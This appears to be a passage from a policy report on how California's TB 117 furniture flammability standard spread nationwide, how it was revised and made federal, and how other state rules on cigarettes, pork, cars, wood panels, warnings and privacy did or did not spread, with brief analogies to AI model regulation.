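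Advocates, by contrast, have tended to overstate how far the rule spread. According to the Green Science Policy Institute's *Flame Retardants in Furniture*, companies followed the California rule "across all of North America". That claim is too strong even for the United States before 2005, and the couch study did not cover Canada or Mexico.

### Why makers did not split production

Many furniture makers did not choose the chemicals in their foam, and some may not have known which ones it contained. Boston University's account of the couch study explained that most makers buy foam from a vendor, who buys the flame retardant from another vendor, and that information about which chemical was used is often lost along the way. CPSC reported in 2008 that furniture makers usually buy cushions made to order by specialist fabricators. This supply chain may be why 21 of the 34 couches without a TB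 117 label still contained a flame retardant.

A foam supplier that serves many furniture makers has its own reasons to avoid producing both treated and untreated foam. It would have to store them separately and keep untreated foam out of California orders. The two may also be hard to keep apart during production. Stapleton and colleagues found two different retardants together in four couches, and suggested that one cause might be foam producers not cleaning their large mixing vats between batches.

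Most furniture makers were small firms, and making a second version of a sofa costs a small firm more per unit. CPSC counted more than 1,600 manufacturers and importers in 2008, over 97 percent of them small businesses by the federal definition. The 50 largest accounted for about two thirds of sales by value. A small firm may also have had little say over which foam its supplier offered if the supplier's biggest customers sold nationwide and wanted foam they could use in any state.

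AI has a similar supply chain. Many companies build products on a frontier developer's model without training their own. If the developer changes the model itself to meet a California standard, those companies get the change too, even those with no customers in the state.

Selling through national chains probably added to the pressure, since a maker cannot easily control which state a sofa ends up in. But the risk of an inspection was small. Home Furnishings Business reported in 2013 that the California bureau tested about 50 products a month, mostly from shops. If Californians bought 12 percent of the 30.5 million pieces that CPSC estimated the industry made each year, the bureau tested roughly one piece in 6,000. A maker would also have had to consider how a fine or a halt to sales would affect its relationship with the retailer.

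Fear of lawsuits is a less certain explanation. A maker that treated its foam for California but not for Ohio could expect a lawyer to raise the difference after a fatal fire in Ohio. This motive is plausible, but it is an inference. The lawsuits that Home Furnishings Business described were about the chemicals themselves. In 2011 California added TDCPP to its list of substances known to cause cancer, so products containing it needed a warning. By early 2013 around 20 furniture companies faced the threat of a lawsuit for omitting the warning. That gave makers a reason to stop using TDCPP, though the state's flame test was still a reason to treat the foam with some chemical.

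At least one company, Ikea, sold different versions in different markets. Malin Nasman, who worked on product requirements for Ikea in North America, told a trade meeting that TB 117 required "a special range of upholstered furniture" that the company could never sell in Europe because of the chemicals. Nasman also said that Ikea generally follows the strictest regulation among its markets, but one product couldn't serve both markets here because California's test pushed the company to add those chemicals. Nasman did not make clear whether Ikea sold the special range only in California or throughout the United States. Either way, Ikea could make two versions when it had a strong enough reason, with the help of around 1,000 suppliers and its own testing laboratories.

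The industry's later lobbying also suggests that makers valued a single standard. McIntyre (2015) reported that in October 2015 the American Home Furnishings Alliance asked CPSC to make California's new cigarette test mandatory nationwide. CPSC staff thought this would cost the industry less than $5 million a year, or about 16 cents per piece of furniture.

### After California dropped the flame test

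California's 2013 decision to drop the flame test created a natural experiment, because the law in Ohio stayed the same. If retardants then disappeared from new sofas in Ohio, California's rule was probably the reason they had been there. If makers kept using them, they must have had some other reason.

Researchers should measure the chemicals in new foam. Testing whether furniture passes the new cigarette test would reveal very little, since most furniture across the country could already pass a similar one before 2013. The most useful furniture to test dates from 2015 to 2019, after the new standard became compulsory and before California banned most flame retardants in new furniture in 2020. Even in those years, the cancer warnings for TDCPP and growing public concern about flame retardants could have led makers to drop some chemicals without any change in the fire test.

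The couch and blood measurements above all predate 2013, so they cannot show how quickly makers outside California responded. In 2016 CPSC staff thought they had too little information to predict whether makers would keep using retardants under the new test. But California had made the question easier to study by requiring furniture labels that state whether the product contains retardants. Researchers could record these labels in shops in other states and test foam samples to check them.

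The end of PentaBDE gives some idea of how fast the furniture supply can change, since the only couch from 2005 or later that contained it dated from 2005. But that change came from the top of the supply chain. In 2013 foam suppliers could still buy retardants, so each had to decide whether to stop using them, and the change may have been slower.

Old furniture stays in homes long after new designs reach shops. About one in six of the couches that volunteers took foam samples from in 2010 and 2011 still contained PentaBDE. *Household Exposures to Polybrominated Diphenyl Ethers (PBDEs) in a Wisconsin Cohort* reports no significant change in PBDE blood levels among a group of adults in the four years after they were first tested in 2004–05. *Polybrominated diphenyl ether serum concentrations in a Californian population of children* reports that companies kept using existing stocks of the chemicals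 after US production stopped, and that large amounts remained in homes.

CPSC's figures allow a rough estimate of how long furniture treated under TB 117 will stay in use. If every maker had stopped treating foam at the start of 2015 and every piece of furniture lasted exactly 16 years, a quarter of the furniture in use at the end of 2026 would still date from before the change, and the last of that older furniture would leave homes at the end of 2030. Since furniture doesn't all last the same time, a second estimate assumes that people discard the same small share of their furniture each year, regardless of age, with the same average life. In that case, nearly half of the furniture in use at the end of 2026 would be from before 2015.

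This delay makes blood a poor guide to what furniture makers were doing at the time, since a person's exposure depends partly on when they last bought a sofa. Researchers can get around this by measuring the same people before and after they replace their furniture. *Flame retardant biomarker changes with furniture replacement after flammability standard update*, which the Green Science Policy Institute includes in its list of research, concerns this kind of change in biomarkers, which are traces of a chemical or its breakdown products in the body. Such studies can show whether a new sofa reduces a person's exposure, but finding out whether makers changed their sofas nationwide still requires testing foam from new furniture in several states.

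## Fire tests: whether the standard worked, and how it was revised and made federal

Manufacturers across the country treated their foam to pass TB 117, but passing the test is only useful if treated furniture is safer in a house fire. Government laboratories that compared treated and untreated foam mostly found little difference.

### Treated and untreated foam

The federal government had evidence against TB 117 by 1985. Babrauskas and Krasny wrote *Fire Behavior of Upholstered Furniture* for the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the federal laboratory now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report reviewed engineering data on how furniture ignites, how fast flames spread across it and how much heat it releases. When the California Department of Consumer Affairs proposed replacing TB 117 in 2013, it said the NBS had found no significant differences between foam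 formulated to pass the test and untreated foam.

CPSC staff later touched a small flame to two whole upholstered chairs, one with a flame retardant in the foam and one without. Flames engulfed both within four minutes, according to Callahan, Roe and Hawthorne (2012) in the Chicago Tribune. Dale Ray, who oversaw the agency's chair tests in 2009, said that the foam treatment gave no significant protection and that the chairs produced similar amounts of smoke, according to the Boston radio station WBUR (2012). The smoke matters because smoke inhalation, alone or combined with burns, causes about 92 percent of deaths in house fires.

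Two chairs alone would be weak evidence, but California's regulators read the agency's fuller analysis, *Upholstered Furniture Full Scale Chair Tests* (Mehta, 2012), as consistent with the NBS finding. Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organization, also found that retardants in cushions gave no meaningful protection.

Treated foam could even do worse than untreated foam against cigarettes, which usually make furniture smoulder (burn slowly without a flame). CPSC research from 2005 found that a smouldering cigarette did more damage to the cover fabric when the foam underneath contained a relatively low concentration of flame retardant than when it contained none. Between May 2004 and April 2005, CPSC staff ran more than 1,000 smouldering tests on small mock-ups, using 38 fabrics and 11 foams.

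The 2005 finding concerns damage to fabric, so it doesn't show that treated foam caused extra deaths. It is still a bad sign for a fire standard, because cigarettes cause most of the deaths that a furniture standard could prevent. The table gives CPSC's yearly averages from 2011 to 2013 for accidental house fires that began when one of these sources ignited upholstered furniture.

| | Cigarettes and other smoking materials | Matches, lighters and candles |
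|---|---|---|
| Fires | 1,100 | 600 |
| Deaths | 170 | 20 |
| Injuries | 240 | 120 |
| Property damage | $58 million | $29 million |

The chair tests make it hard to credit TB 117 with the low number of deaths from small flames, even though makers had been treating foam for decades. Child-resistant lighters are a more likely reason.

### Why passing the test did not protect a sofa

TB 117 exposed bare foam to a small flame. The bureau itself explained in 2013 that in a real fire, the fabric cover usually catches fire first, and the flames that reach the foam are far larger than the one in the test. CPSC had concluded in 1997 that the cover fabric affects how furniture burns more than the filling does, yet TB 117 required the fabric to withstand a small flame for only one second, compared with 12 seconds for the foam.

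Vytenis Babrauskas, the NBS review's lead author, described the same fault to the Tribune's reporters. He said that once the fabric is burning, its flames overwhelm even treated foam: "The fire just laughs at it." In his view, household furniture contained enough flame retardant to threaten people's health but too little to stop a fire.

TB 117 was a proxy test, a small, inexpensive test meant to predict how a whole product will behave in real use. Proxy tests can be useful because burning a sofa from every production run is impractical, but they need to be checked against whole products. California's rule never required this check. Manufacturers designed their foam to pass the proxy test and had no legal reason to find out how much flame retardant a whole sofa would need in a real fire.

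*Flame Retardants in Furniture Foam* (Babrauskas, Blum and colleagues, 2011) weighs the benefits of treated foam against its risks and presents TB 117 as an example of why officials should consider the environmental effects of a fire-safety measure before it comes into wide use. Arlene Blum, a co-author, campaigned against these chemicals, but the main criticism of the test does not depend on her, because the NBS review made it in 1985 and the California bureau eventually agreed.

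### The chemical industry's defence

For years, chemical companies relied on another NBS study to support their claim that flame retardants save lives. In 1987 the industry commissioned Babrauskas's team to find out how much protection the most potent retardants could provide. The industry chose the chemicals, and the team built chairs, television cabinets and other items using them. The team then set fire to a room of treated items and a room of untreated ones, and concluded that people in the treated room would have 15 times as long to escape.

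That result is good evidence that large amounts of the right retardant can slow a fire. But it provides little evidence about TB 117, because the test items contained far more retardant than ordinary household goods do, and a chemical that works at a high dose may do almost nothing at the dose in a sofa. Babrauskas said such quantities were typical of aircraft and naval equipment, where buyers care less about cost. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, denied misrepresenting the study and noted that it had said only that retardants "can provide" the 15-fold increase.

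Other NBS experiments offer the industry some support. *Burning Behavior of Upholstered Furniture Mockups* reports that mock-ups with treated polyurethane foam burned more slowly than untreated ones, though both reached a similar peak rate of heat release. Slower burning could give people more time to escape. However, the CPSC chairs, which were closer to what people have at home, showed no such benefit.

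In 2012 the industry began citing a new paper by Matthew Blais, director of fire technology at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas and an adviser to the American Chemistry Council. Blais used data from an arson study in which his staff had burned 79 pieces of mock-up furniture, and concluded that the retardants in typical home furniture substantially improve safety. Callahan and colleagues examined the underlying data and found that his main evidence was a slow-burning chair that his own staff had excluded as an outlier. They also found that a fabric he described as common in furniture was a theatre-curtain material designed to put itself out.

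Only seven comparisons in the arson data isolated the kind of treated foam common in American furniture. In four of them, fire spread faster on the treated foam. Treated foam generally produced less heat at its peak, but most of the untreated foam was twice as dense and so contained more fuel. Blais defended his conclusions and said later tests supported them. The seven comparisons are too few and too mixed to show a benefit.

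Marshall Moore, a Chemtura executive, argued before a Senate committee in July 2012 that furniture fires had fallen sharply since 1980 while the use of retardants in foam had grown. Both trends are real, and the California bureau put the national fall in fires involving upholstered furniture at 80 percent. But over the same period fewer people smoked, more homes had smoke alarms, and cigarettes and lighters became safer, so we can't tell from the national trend how much, if at all, treated foam contributed.

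### Health effects

The health concerns are best established for PentaBDE. EPA is concerned that some chemicals in the PBDE family last a long time in the environment, build up in living things and are toxic, and it considers effects on the brain and behaviour the main risk to people. Green Science Policy Institute's *Why we need fire-safe furniture without flame retardants* (2013) cites human studies that link PentaBDE to lower IQ, hyperactivity, hormone disruption and reduced fertility. These links don't prove causation, though animal studies also found reproductive, neurological and developmental damage. The main worry about TDCPP, the chlorinated compound that became common after 2005, is cancer. CPSC researchers estimated in 2006 that using it in furniture would expose young children to nearly twice the daily dose the agency considered acceptable. The chemical industry cites a 2008 European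 Union assessment that found no cancer concern for consumers who breathe it in or for children who swallow it. Less is known about other replacements. In its manufacturer's studies, rats given high doses of Firemaster 550 had offspring with low birth weights and skeletal malformations. CPSC staff wrote in 2016 that they lacked the toxicity and exposure data to judge the risks of many newer retardants.

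### Why the rule lasted 38 years

The California bureau could have revised TB 117 at any time without a new law, but it kept the flame test for 28 years after the NBS review.

The rule survived partly because powerful industries wanted it to, and the tobacco industry was one of the first. Lawmakers had been trying since the 1920s to require cigarettes less likely to start fires, and California's regulators wrote TB 117 partly because those efforts had failed. Tobacco companies feared that customers would dislike such cigarettes, so they preferred that officials regulate furniture instead.

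Callahan and colleagues traced the companies' campaign through internal documents released after lawsuits over smoking. In 1989 Peter Sparber, a former vice president of the industry's Tobacco Institute, helped organize the National Association of State Fire Marshals, whose members were the top fire officials in each state. He became its legislative consultant, supposedly as a volunteer, but for several years he billed the institute $200 an hour for the work, including time on the marshals' petition for federal rules on flame-retardant furniture. Tom Brace, a founder of the association, said the marshals had made their own decisions and had not known at first that the institute was paying Sparber.

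Once states began to require safer cigarettes, the tobacco industry had little reason to care about furniture flammability. Sparber went on to work for makers of flame retardants, who benefited from TB 117 because it created demand for their products. The three largest, Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, were the only members of Citizens for Fire Safety, which described itself as a coalition of fire professionals, doctors and community activists. The group took in about $17 million between 2008 and 2010 and spent most of its money on lobbying and political expenses.

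Bills to change the rule failed repeatedly in California. Mark Leno, the state senator behind several of them, said he had been losing for five years. In 2011 the group's best-known witness, the burn surgeon David Heimbach, told state legislators about a seven-week-old baby who had died after a candle set fire to a pillow without flame retardants. The legislators voted the bill down. Records showed no such baby or fire. Heimbach first said he had told the story as an anecdote and not under oath, and later said he had changed details to protect a patient's privacy.

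These records show how hard the industry worked to keep the rule. They don't prove that its lobbying decided each vote, since legislators may also have feared that weakening a fire standard would cost lives. TB 117's national reach made the lobbying more worthwhile. Manufacturers used the same treated foam across the country, so a vote in Sacramento could protect the chemical companies' sales in all 50 states. Families in states such as Ohio also had the chemicals in their homes, but they had no representatives in the California legislature.

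A federal standard could have replaced California's, but CPSC never finished one. CPSC staff recount that the fire marshals petitioned for federal rules in 1993 and that the agency began work on open-flame fires the next year. In 1997 staff thought a standard was feasible but recommended waiting for more evidence on whether the chemicals manufacturers might use would harm people. The agency widened the project to cover cigarettes in 2003, proposed a standard in 2008, and then found that the proposed test didn't work well. In 2012 its chairman, Inez Tenenbaum, advised California not to wait, because the federal process was "so onerous".

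The Tribune series appeared in May 2012. In June, Governor Jerry Brown ordered an overhaul of TB 117, and in July senators questioned chemical executives at a hearing in Washington. Leno said the investigation had "completely altered the debate". It was probably not the only cause of the change, since researchers had recently found retardants in most baby products they tested, and California had listed TDCPP as a cause of cancer. The furniture makers' trade group also backed a new standard, so the chemical companies had lost the support of their biggest customers.

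### A cigarette test, a label and a ban

The replacement, TB 117-2013, took effect in January 2014, a year and a half after Brown's order. Makers had until January 2015 to comply. The bureau dropped the open-flame test for foam and focused mainly on the cover fabric.

To test a fabric, a technician wraps it around two blocks of standard foam, each two inches thick, and sets them at a right angle like the seat and back of a chair. The technician lays a lit cigarette in the crevice between them and covers it with a piece of sheeting. The fabric passes if the char has spread less than 1.8 inches up the vertical block after 45 minutes. A maker can use a fabric that fails, but only over a barrier material that passes a similar test. Filling and decking (the cloth that supports loose seat cushions) have their own cigarette tests.

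California's earlier rule had changed how the industry made furniture, but the new one required little change from most manufacturers. The bureau based its test on ASTM E1353, a voluntary industry standard that, by the bureau's estimate, 80 to 85 percent of US manufacturers already met. That standard came from a test that the Upholstered Furniture Action Council introduced in 1979, and the council was one of several trade associations that recommended the standard to the bureau.

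Dropping the flame test let makers leave out flame retardants but did not require them to. California dealt with that in two further steps. First, Senate Bill 1019 required furniture labels, from January 2015, to state whether a product contained added flame retardants, which the law defined as more than 1,000 parts per million in the product or any of its covered components. Buyers could then choose an untreated sofa without sending foam to a laboratory.

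In 2018 the state passed a ban that took effect in 2020. According to the Green Science Policy Institute, it covers most flame retardant chemicals in new upholstered furniture, mattresses and children's products. Before 2014, makers of ordinary foam sofas had to use these chemicals in practice to sell in California, but by 2020 using them could keep a sofa out of the state.

### Why federal staff advised against the new test

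In September 2016, CPSC staff advised against the furniture industry's request to make TB 117-2013 mandatory nationwide, though they took furniture fires seriously. CPSC estimated that an average of 4,700 fires a year started in upholstered furniture between 2011 and 2013, killing 390 people, injuring 660 and causing $238 million in property damage annually. These figures are higher than those in the earlier table because they include fires from causes that a standard for cigarettes and small flames would not address.

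The staff's main objection was that nobody had shown that TB 117-2013 predicted how real furniture burns. They knew of no study that had compared results from the small mock-ups with those from full-size furniture. The standard contains a similar warning that a material's performance in a mock-up does not necessarily indicate its performance in full-size furniture.

The agency had run into the same problem with its own 2008 proposal, which also relied on small mock-ups. Staff had estimated that the standard would bring more than $400 million a year in benefits for no more than $57 million in costs. They then built full-size chairs with a fire barrier that had done well in the small open-flame tests. The barrier did not consistently stop the chairs from smouldering, and it only partly reduced the severity of open-flame fires. The estimated benefits depended on the small tests predicting how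 real furniture would burn, and the experiments did not show that they could.

Staff also doubted that different laboratories would get the same result from TB 117-2013. Foam varies from batch to batch, and the standard cotton velvet varies from roll to roll, partly because cotton differs between crops. The bureau had ordered only one batch of its standard foam, so it did not know how much a second batch might change the results. Smouldering also often travelled down into the crevice, where it could not be captured by measuring char up the fabric with a ruler. Staff preferred to weigh how much foam had burned, and to use foam three inches thick so that the mock-up's wooden frame did not burn too.

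The California bureau had called the ASTM test reliable and reproducible but gave no data to support this. CPSC staff had years of test results, so their view deserves more weight. They expected both the costs and the benefits of a national rule to be small, since most furniture already complied. They recommended ending the federal project rather than adopting either standard, and putting effort into research, public education, smoke alarms, sprinklers and better voluntary standards.

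Later fire figures don't settle the disagreement. In a later briefing, Lock, who managed CPSC's furniture project, reported an average of 4,400 fires and 470 deaths a year for 2014 to 2016, which was fewer fires but more deaths than in the previous three years. TB 117-2013 became compulsory in California only in 2015, when most homes still had older furniture, so it can't explain much of either change.

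### How Congress made the test national

Congress adopted the standard anyway, through an act signed on 27 December 2020. The act ordered that TB 117-2013 "shall be considered to be a flammability standard" of CPSC from June 2021. CPSC staff therefore did not have to solve the technical problems and assemble the findings that federal law usually requires first. The agency only had to add the standard to federal regulations, where it became Part 1640 of Title 16.

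Vice and Kim (2021) set out the federal rule's terms for the agency's commissioners in *Upholstered Furniture Flammability Standard (TB 117-2013) Direct Final Rule*. Because up to 95 percent of upholstered furniture on the US market already met the standard, Vice and Kim saw no significant burden in enforcing it from the first day. Makers got an extra year to add a permanent label stating that the product complied with the federal requirements. The label also serves as the maker's certification.

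The larger change for makers was a new limit on what states could require. Under the usual federal law on flammable fabrics, a federal standard preempts, or displaces, state standards that address the same fire risk, unless they are identical. A state might have argued that a rule about open flames addressed a different risk from a federal rule about cigarettes. The 2020 act rules out that argument by barring states and cities from having their own requirements to prevent or slow fires in upholstered furniture. The exceptions are TB 117-2013 and most of the California regulations that go with it.

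States may still regulate the health risks of furniture if the law is not designed to protect against fire. California's ban on flame retardants appears to fit this exception, and another state could pass a similar ban. But no state could now bring back the 1975 flame test or require a better one.

### How mistakes and corrections spread

Because manufacturers followed TB 117 even in states that had never adopted it, a mistake by one small agency put flame retardants into homes across the country. The spread of the rule may also have made the mistake harder to notice. If only Californians had bought treated furniture, researchers could have compared furniture fires in California with those elsewhere. But nearly all the couches from 2005 to 2010 in the Duke University study contained retardants, wherever people had bought them, so there was almost no untreated group left for comparison.

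The correction could spread the same way. No other state required treated foam, so once California stopped requiring it, a manufacturer could legally remove the chemicals from its entire production, and save money because untreated foam is cheaper. If 20 other states had copied TB 117 into their own laws, manufacturers would have had to keep treating foam until those states changed their laws too. In this respect, a de facto national rule is easier to undo than one that many states have enacted.

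Federal adoption has made the standard harder to correct. The act refers to the version of TB 117-2013 published in June 2013, and it protects California's accompanying regulations as they stood when the act became law. If the CPSC staff's doubts prove right, the California bureau probably can't fix the test on its own, as it could in 2013. The change would have to come from CPSC or Congress.

A flawed California test for AI models could spread in the same way if developers trained one model to pass it and sold that model everywhere. A correction could reach users faster than it did with furniture, because a developer can replace a model on its own servers in a day, while a treated sofa may stay in use for 16 years. But someone would first have to compare the test with how models behave in real use, and the agency would have to be free to change it.

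## Comparative cases: state standards that did and did not spread

TB 117 was one rule about one product, and furniture makers may have been unusual in following it nationwide. Six other state rules, on cigarettes, pork, cars, wood panels, chemical warnings and personal data, give a better idea of when companies apply one state's rule across the country. Several of these rules spread mainly because other states passed their own laws.

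### Cigarettes

New York's cigarette rule, which addressed many of the same fires, is the main counterexample to TB 117. From June 2004, any cigarette sold in the state had to be likely to go out when left unsmoked. In the test, a technician lays lit cigarettes on a stack of filter paper, and no more than 25 percent may burn their full length. *Impact of reduced ignition propensity cigarette regulation on consumer smoking behavior* gives the same limit for the later American and Canadian laws.

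Like TB 117, this was a performance standard. Cigarette makers usually met it by adding bands of less porous paper, which tend to put the cigarette out unless someone is drawing on it. *Cigarette ignition propensity, smoking behavior, and toxicant exposure* compares the bands to "speed bumps" and notes that the industry had had the technology for decades.

*Effect of the New York State cigarette fire safety standard* (Connolly et al., 2005) tested whether the companies had also changed the cigarettes they sold in other states. It compared the same brands bought in New York, Massachusetts and California. In the ignition test, about 10 percent of the New York cigarettes burned their full length, compared with 99.8 percent of those from the other two states. The companies had made a safer version for New York and kept selling the old one elsewhere.

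This is better evidence than anything available for furniture, because it compares the same brands over the same period. It also weakens fear of lawsuits as an explanation for the furniture makers' behaviour. The tobacco companies sold the less safe version outside New York even though, after a fatal fire in Boston, a lawyer could have pointed out that they sold a safer version of the same brand in New York.

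Cigarette companies probably made a separate version for New York because it was cheap to do so. Most states require a tax stamp on each pack, so distributors already had to track where cigarettes went. Americans bought close to 20 billion packs a year, and about 94 percent of the population lived outside New York. If the special paper had cost a tenth of a cent more per pack (an illustrative figure), using it everywhere would have added almost $19 million a year across the industry. A few very large companies could produce a second version for less than that, while a small furniture maker might have spent more on making a second version of its sofas than on treating all its foam.

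The rule then spread by law. Canada adopted a similar one in 2005, and by 2011 all fifty states and the District of Columbia had passed such laws, according to *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths*. Companies came to prefer a single version only after many states had acted. In 2007, when about twenty states had passed laws, R.J. Reynolds announced that it would convert all its cigarettes by the end of 2009.

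That change of mind fits the inequality from the theory section. A company saves money on a second version only in states without the rule, so the saving shrinks with each new law. Going from one state with 6 percent of sales to a group with 50 percent cuts the saving almost in half. Keeping the two versions apart also becomes more complicated, so once enough states have passed the rule, companies can choose to follow it in the remaining states too.

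### Pork

Proposition 12, which California voters approved in 2018, bans the sale of whole pork cuts from pigs whose mothers were kept in less than 24 square feet each. The ban applies wherever the farm is. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and the state raises very few pigs, so most of the farms that had to change were elsewhere. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2023, and full enforcement began in 2024.

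Meat companies responded to California's pork law by setting up a separate supply chain. They paid some farms extra to give their sows more space, then kept those pigs and their meat apart from the rest on the way to California. Other farms carried on as before. Some of the California-compliant pork also goes to Massachusetts because it has a similar law, but shoppers in Ohio mostly still buy ordinary pork.

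This is a little surprising, because Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to avoid splitting production early, and this change comes at the start, before the pig is born. But thousands of farms already raise pigs separately, so a meat company can convert some of them without duplicating the others. Most of its extra cost comes from tracking the animals and the meat.

Having to split production early therefore favours a single version only when the early stage is one large job that the company would have to repeat for each version. Unlike a pig farm, the main training run of a frontier model fits that description well.

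The law's limited coverage gave companies another reason to raise only some of their pigs to California's standard. The law excludes ground pork and most cooked products, so even a pig raised for California yields some meat that didn't need to comply. Raising every pig to the standard would have meant paying for space that no law required, with no certainty that buyers elsewhere would pay more.

### Cars

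California's car standards spread mostly by law. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. It made an exception for any state that had adopted standards before 30 March 1966, which only California had done.

California must ask EPA for a waiver before it can enforce a new standard. EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds that California acted arbitrarily, doesn't need the standard to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or has set requirements inconsistent with the federal law on vehicle standards. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) counts more than 100 requests since 1967 and one refusal, in 2008.

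Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards without EPA approval. They must give manufacturers at least two years' notice and copy the standards exactly, so carmakers face at most two sets of standards, California's and the federal government's.

California's vehicle standards took effect in New York with 1993 models and in Massachusetts with 1995 models, according to the California Air Resources Board's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2021). By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards. The board, California's air regulator, estimated that California and these states accounted for 39.7 percent of new light-duty vehicle registrations in 2023.

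According to Vogel, whom Josephson quotes, Congress also raised the national standards to California's level in 1990 and left California free to set stricter ones.

#### One car or two

Carmakers had good reasons to prefer a single standard. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) lists the costs of building cars to two, including extra design work, testing and stock. Dealers also swap cars across state lines, and California could fine a seller $5,000 for each car that didn't meet its standards.

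Even so, manufacturers managed the markets separately. California's 1990 programme limited the average emissions of all the cars a company sold there, so the company could mix cleaner and dirtier models. General Motors had full-time staff making sure its sales met the average in each state that used the California programme. Honda tried to certify at least some of its cars to both standards, to avoid the trouble of sending the right cars to each state.

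California's requirement for the cleanest types of car also had some de facto spread. Maine had not adopted it, but the states around it had, and manufacturers sold some of those cars in Maine anyway. The National Research Council attributes this to the economics of distribution, since it is easier to supply a small state along with its neighbours. How much money this saved is unknown because manufacturers were reluctant to share cost data with the council, which leaves the same gap as in the furniture case.

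Bargaining was a third route. California had required 2 percent of the cars that the largest carmakers delivered there to be emission-free from 1998, which in practice meant battery-powered. By 1996 an expert panel had concluded that the batteries would not be ready in time. California dropped the requirement for 1998 to 2002, and in return seven manufacturers agreed to sell low-emission cars nationwide several years before federal law could force them to, as the National Research Council recounts. The manufacturers accepted a national standard that neither Congress nor most states had enacted in order to avoid a more expensive rule in California.

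#### Dirtier cars elsewhere

A strict state rule can also make products worse in other states. In *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (2009), Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem examined a plan by 14 states to limit greenhouse gases per mile from new cars. Federal rules already set a minimum for each company's national average fuel economy. Burning less fuel emits less carbon dioxide, so both rules pushed carmakers to improve fuel economy.

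Suppose the federal rule works out to an average of 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and a company is exactly at that limit. States with 40 percent of its sales then require an average of 220. The cleaner cars sold there bring down the company's national average, so it can raise the average in the other states to 270 and still comply:

0.4 × 220 + 0.6 × 270 = 250

In this example, the state rule does not reduce the country's total emissions from new cars. Economists call this offset leakage. It could be smaller in practice, for instance because a company already well below the federal limit gains no useful slack from the state rule. Goulder and colleagues simulated the car market over several years and found that leakage would cancel 70 to 80 percent of the reduction from new cars in the 14 states.

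The published version, *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations* (2012), also counts used cars, whose emissions rise under the policy. Including both kinds of leakage roughly doubles the cost per ton of emissions avoided.

These results come from a model, and the situation it describes ended when the federal government aligned its greenhouse gas standards with California's from the 2012 model year. But the mechanism is simple enough to take seriously. Goulder and Robert Stavins explain that it depends on companies being able to average across cars sold in different states. If every car had to meet the federal limit individually, selling a cleaner car in California would not allow a company to sell a dirtier one in Ohio.

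TB 117 could not have caused leakage of this kind, because no federal rule limited the average flammability of a company's sofas. A company that treated its sofas for California was therefore no freer to sell more flammable ones elsewhere.

#### The fight over the waivers

Other states can adopt only standards for which California has a waiver, so the federal government can undo much of this spread by overturning the waivers. In 2025 Congress passed resolutions to overturn three of them, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent federal regulations by simple majority. Both the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the Act did not cover the waivers.

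President Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day. The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *California v. United States* lists mostly procedural rulings since then. In July 2026 an appeals court held that three trade groups for carmakers and dealers had a right to join the case, which was still pending in November 2026.

The administration went further in February 2026, when EPA repealed the federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. In March the Justice Department sued to block California's previous set of car standards, and in June EPA sent Congress four more California waivers, one of them from 2009 (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2026, *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress*).

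California won the first ruling on those four waivers. On 2 September, Judge Beryl Howell ordered EPA to restore the earlier position as far as it could. She criticized the agency for calling the waivers regulations when it wrote to Congress but ignoring the other implications of that label (Shepardson 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The administration appealed, and senior Republican senators backed the appeal in November. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure on the four waivers (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*).

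Car standards have a vulnerability that TB 117 lacked for most of its history. California needed no federal permission to regulate furniture, so Congress had no waiver to cancel. To override the state, Congress would have had to pass a law setting a federal furniture standard or wait for CPSC to finish one.

### Wood panels

Composite wood, such as plywood and particleboard, often contains glues that release formaldehyde, a gas that can cause cancer. In 2007 California's air regulator approved limits on how much formaldehyde the panels could emit, and phased them in from 2009. The strictest limit for hardwood plywood was 0.05 parts per million in the air of a test chamber. The limits also covered panels inside finished goods, so a cabinet made in China had to comply to be sold in California.

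Congress copied California's limits into federal law in 2010, but EPA did not issue the detailed regulation until 2016, and companies did not have to comply until June 2018. Until then, California was enforcing the limits, but they did not bind companies in other states.

Some companies used California's standard nationwide in the meantime. The retailer Lumber Liquidators sold laminate flooring across the country with labels saying it met the California limits. In 2015 the television programme *60 Minutes* bought 31 boxes of its Chinese-made flooring in five states other than California and had laboratories test them, and only one box passed. The company disputed the test method, which involved taking the boards apart, but later paid California $2.5 million to settle the state's claims.

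This is a reason to be cautious about treating labels as evidence that a standard has spread. The TB 117 labels on couches sold outside California were convincing partly because chemists also found flame retardants in the foam. A label alone shows that a company thought the claim was worth making, but the product may not match the claim.

Wood panels reach buyers much as furniture foam does. A mill sells to a manufacturer, who sells to a distributor or shop, and the mill may not know which state a panel will end up in, so making different versions for different states is awkward. American panel makers also supported the federal law, which would hold imported panels to the same limits. Furniture makers later asked for a national version of TB 117-2013 too, which suggests that companies already meeting a state's standard can help push to extend it.

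### Warnings and privacy rights

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. The warnings often appear on products sold in other states, where no law requires them. Josephson attributes this to cost, since an assembly-line machine that puts a sticker on every product can be cheaper than predicting which ones will go to California and labelling only those. Failing to label a product that needs a warning can bring penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation.

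The explanation is plausible, and such labels do appear in other states, so some companies do this. But Josephson doesn't measure how many. An online shop can easily show the warning only to customers with a California address. The effect outside California is also fairly limited, because a shopper in Ohio gets the information on the label but the chemical may still be in the product.

Privacy rights are even easier to confine to one state. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, lets residents see the personal data a company holds about them, have it deleted, and stop the company from selling it. Companies can usually ask where a customer lives or estimate it from an internet address.

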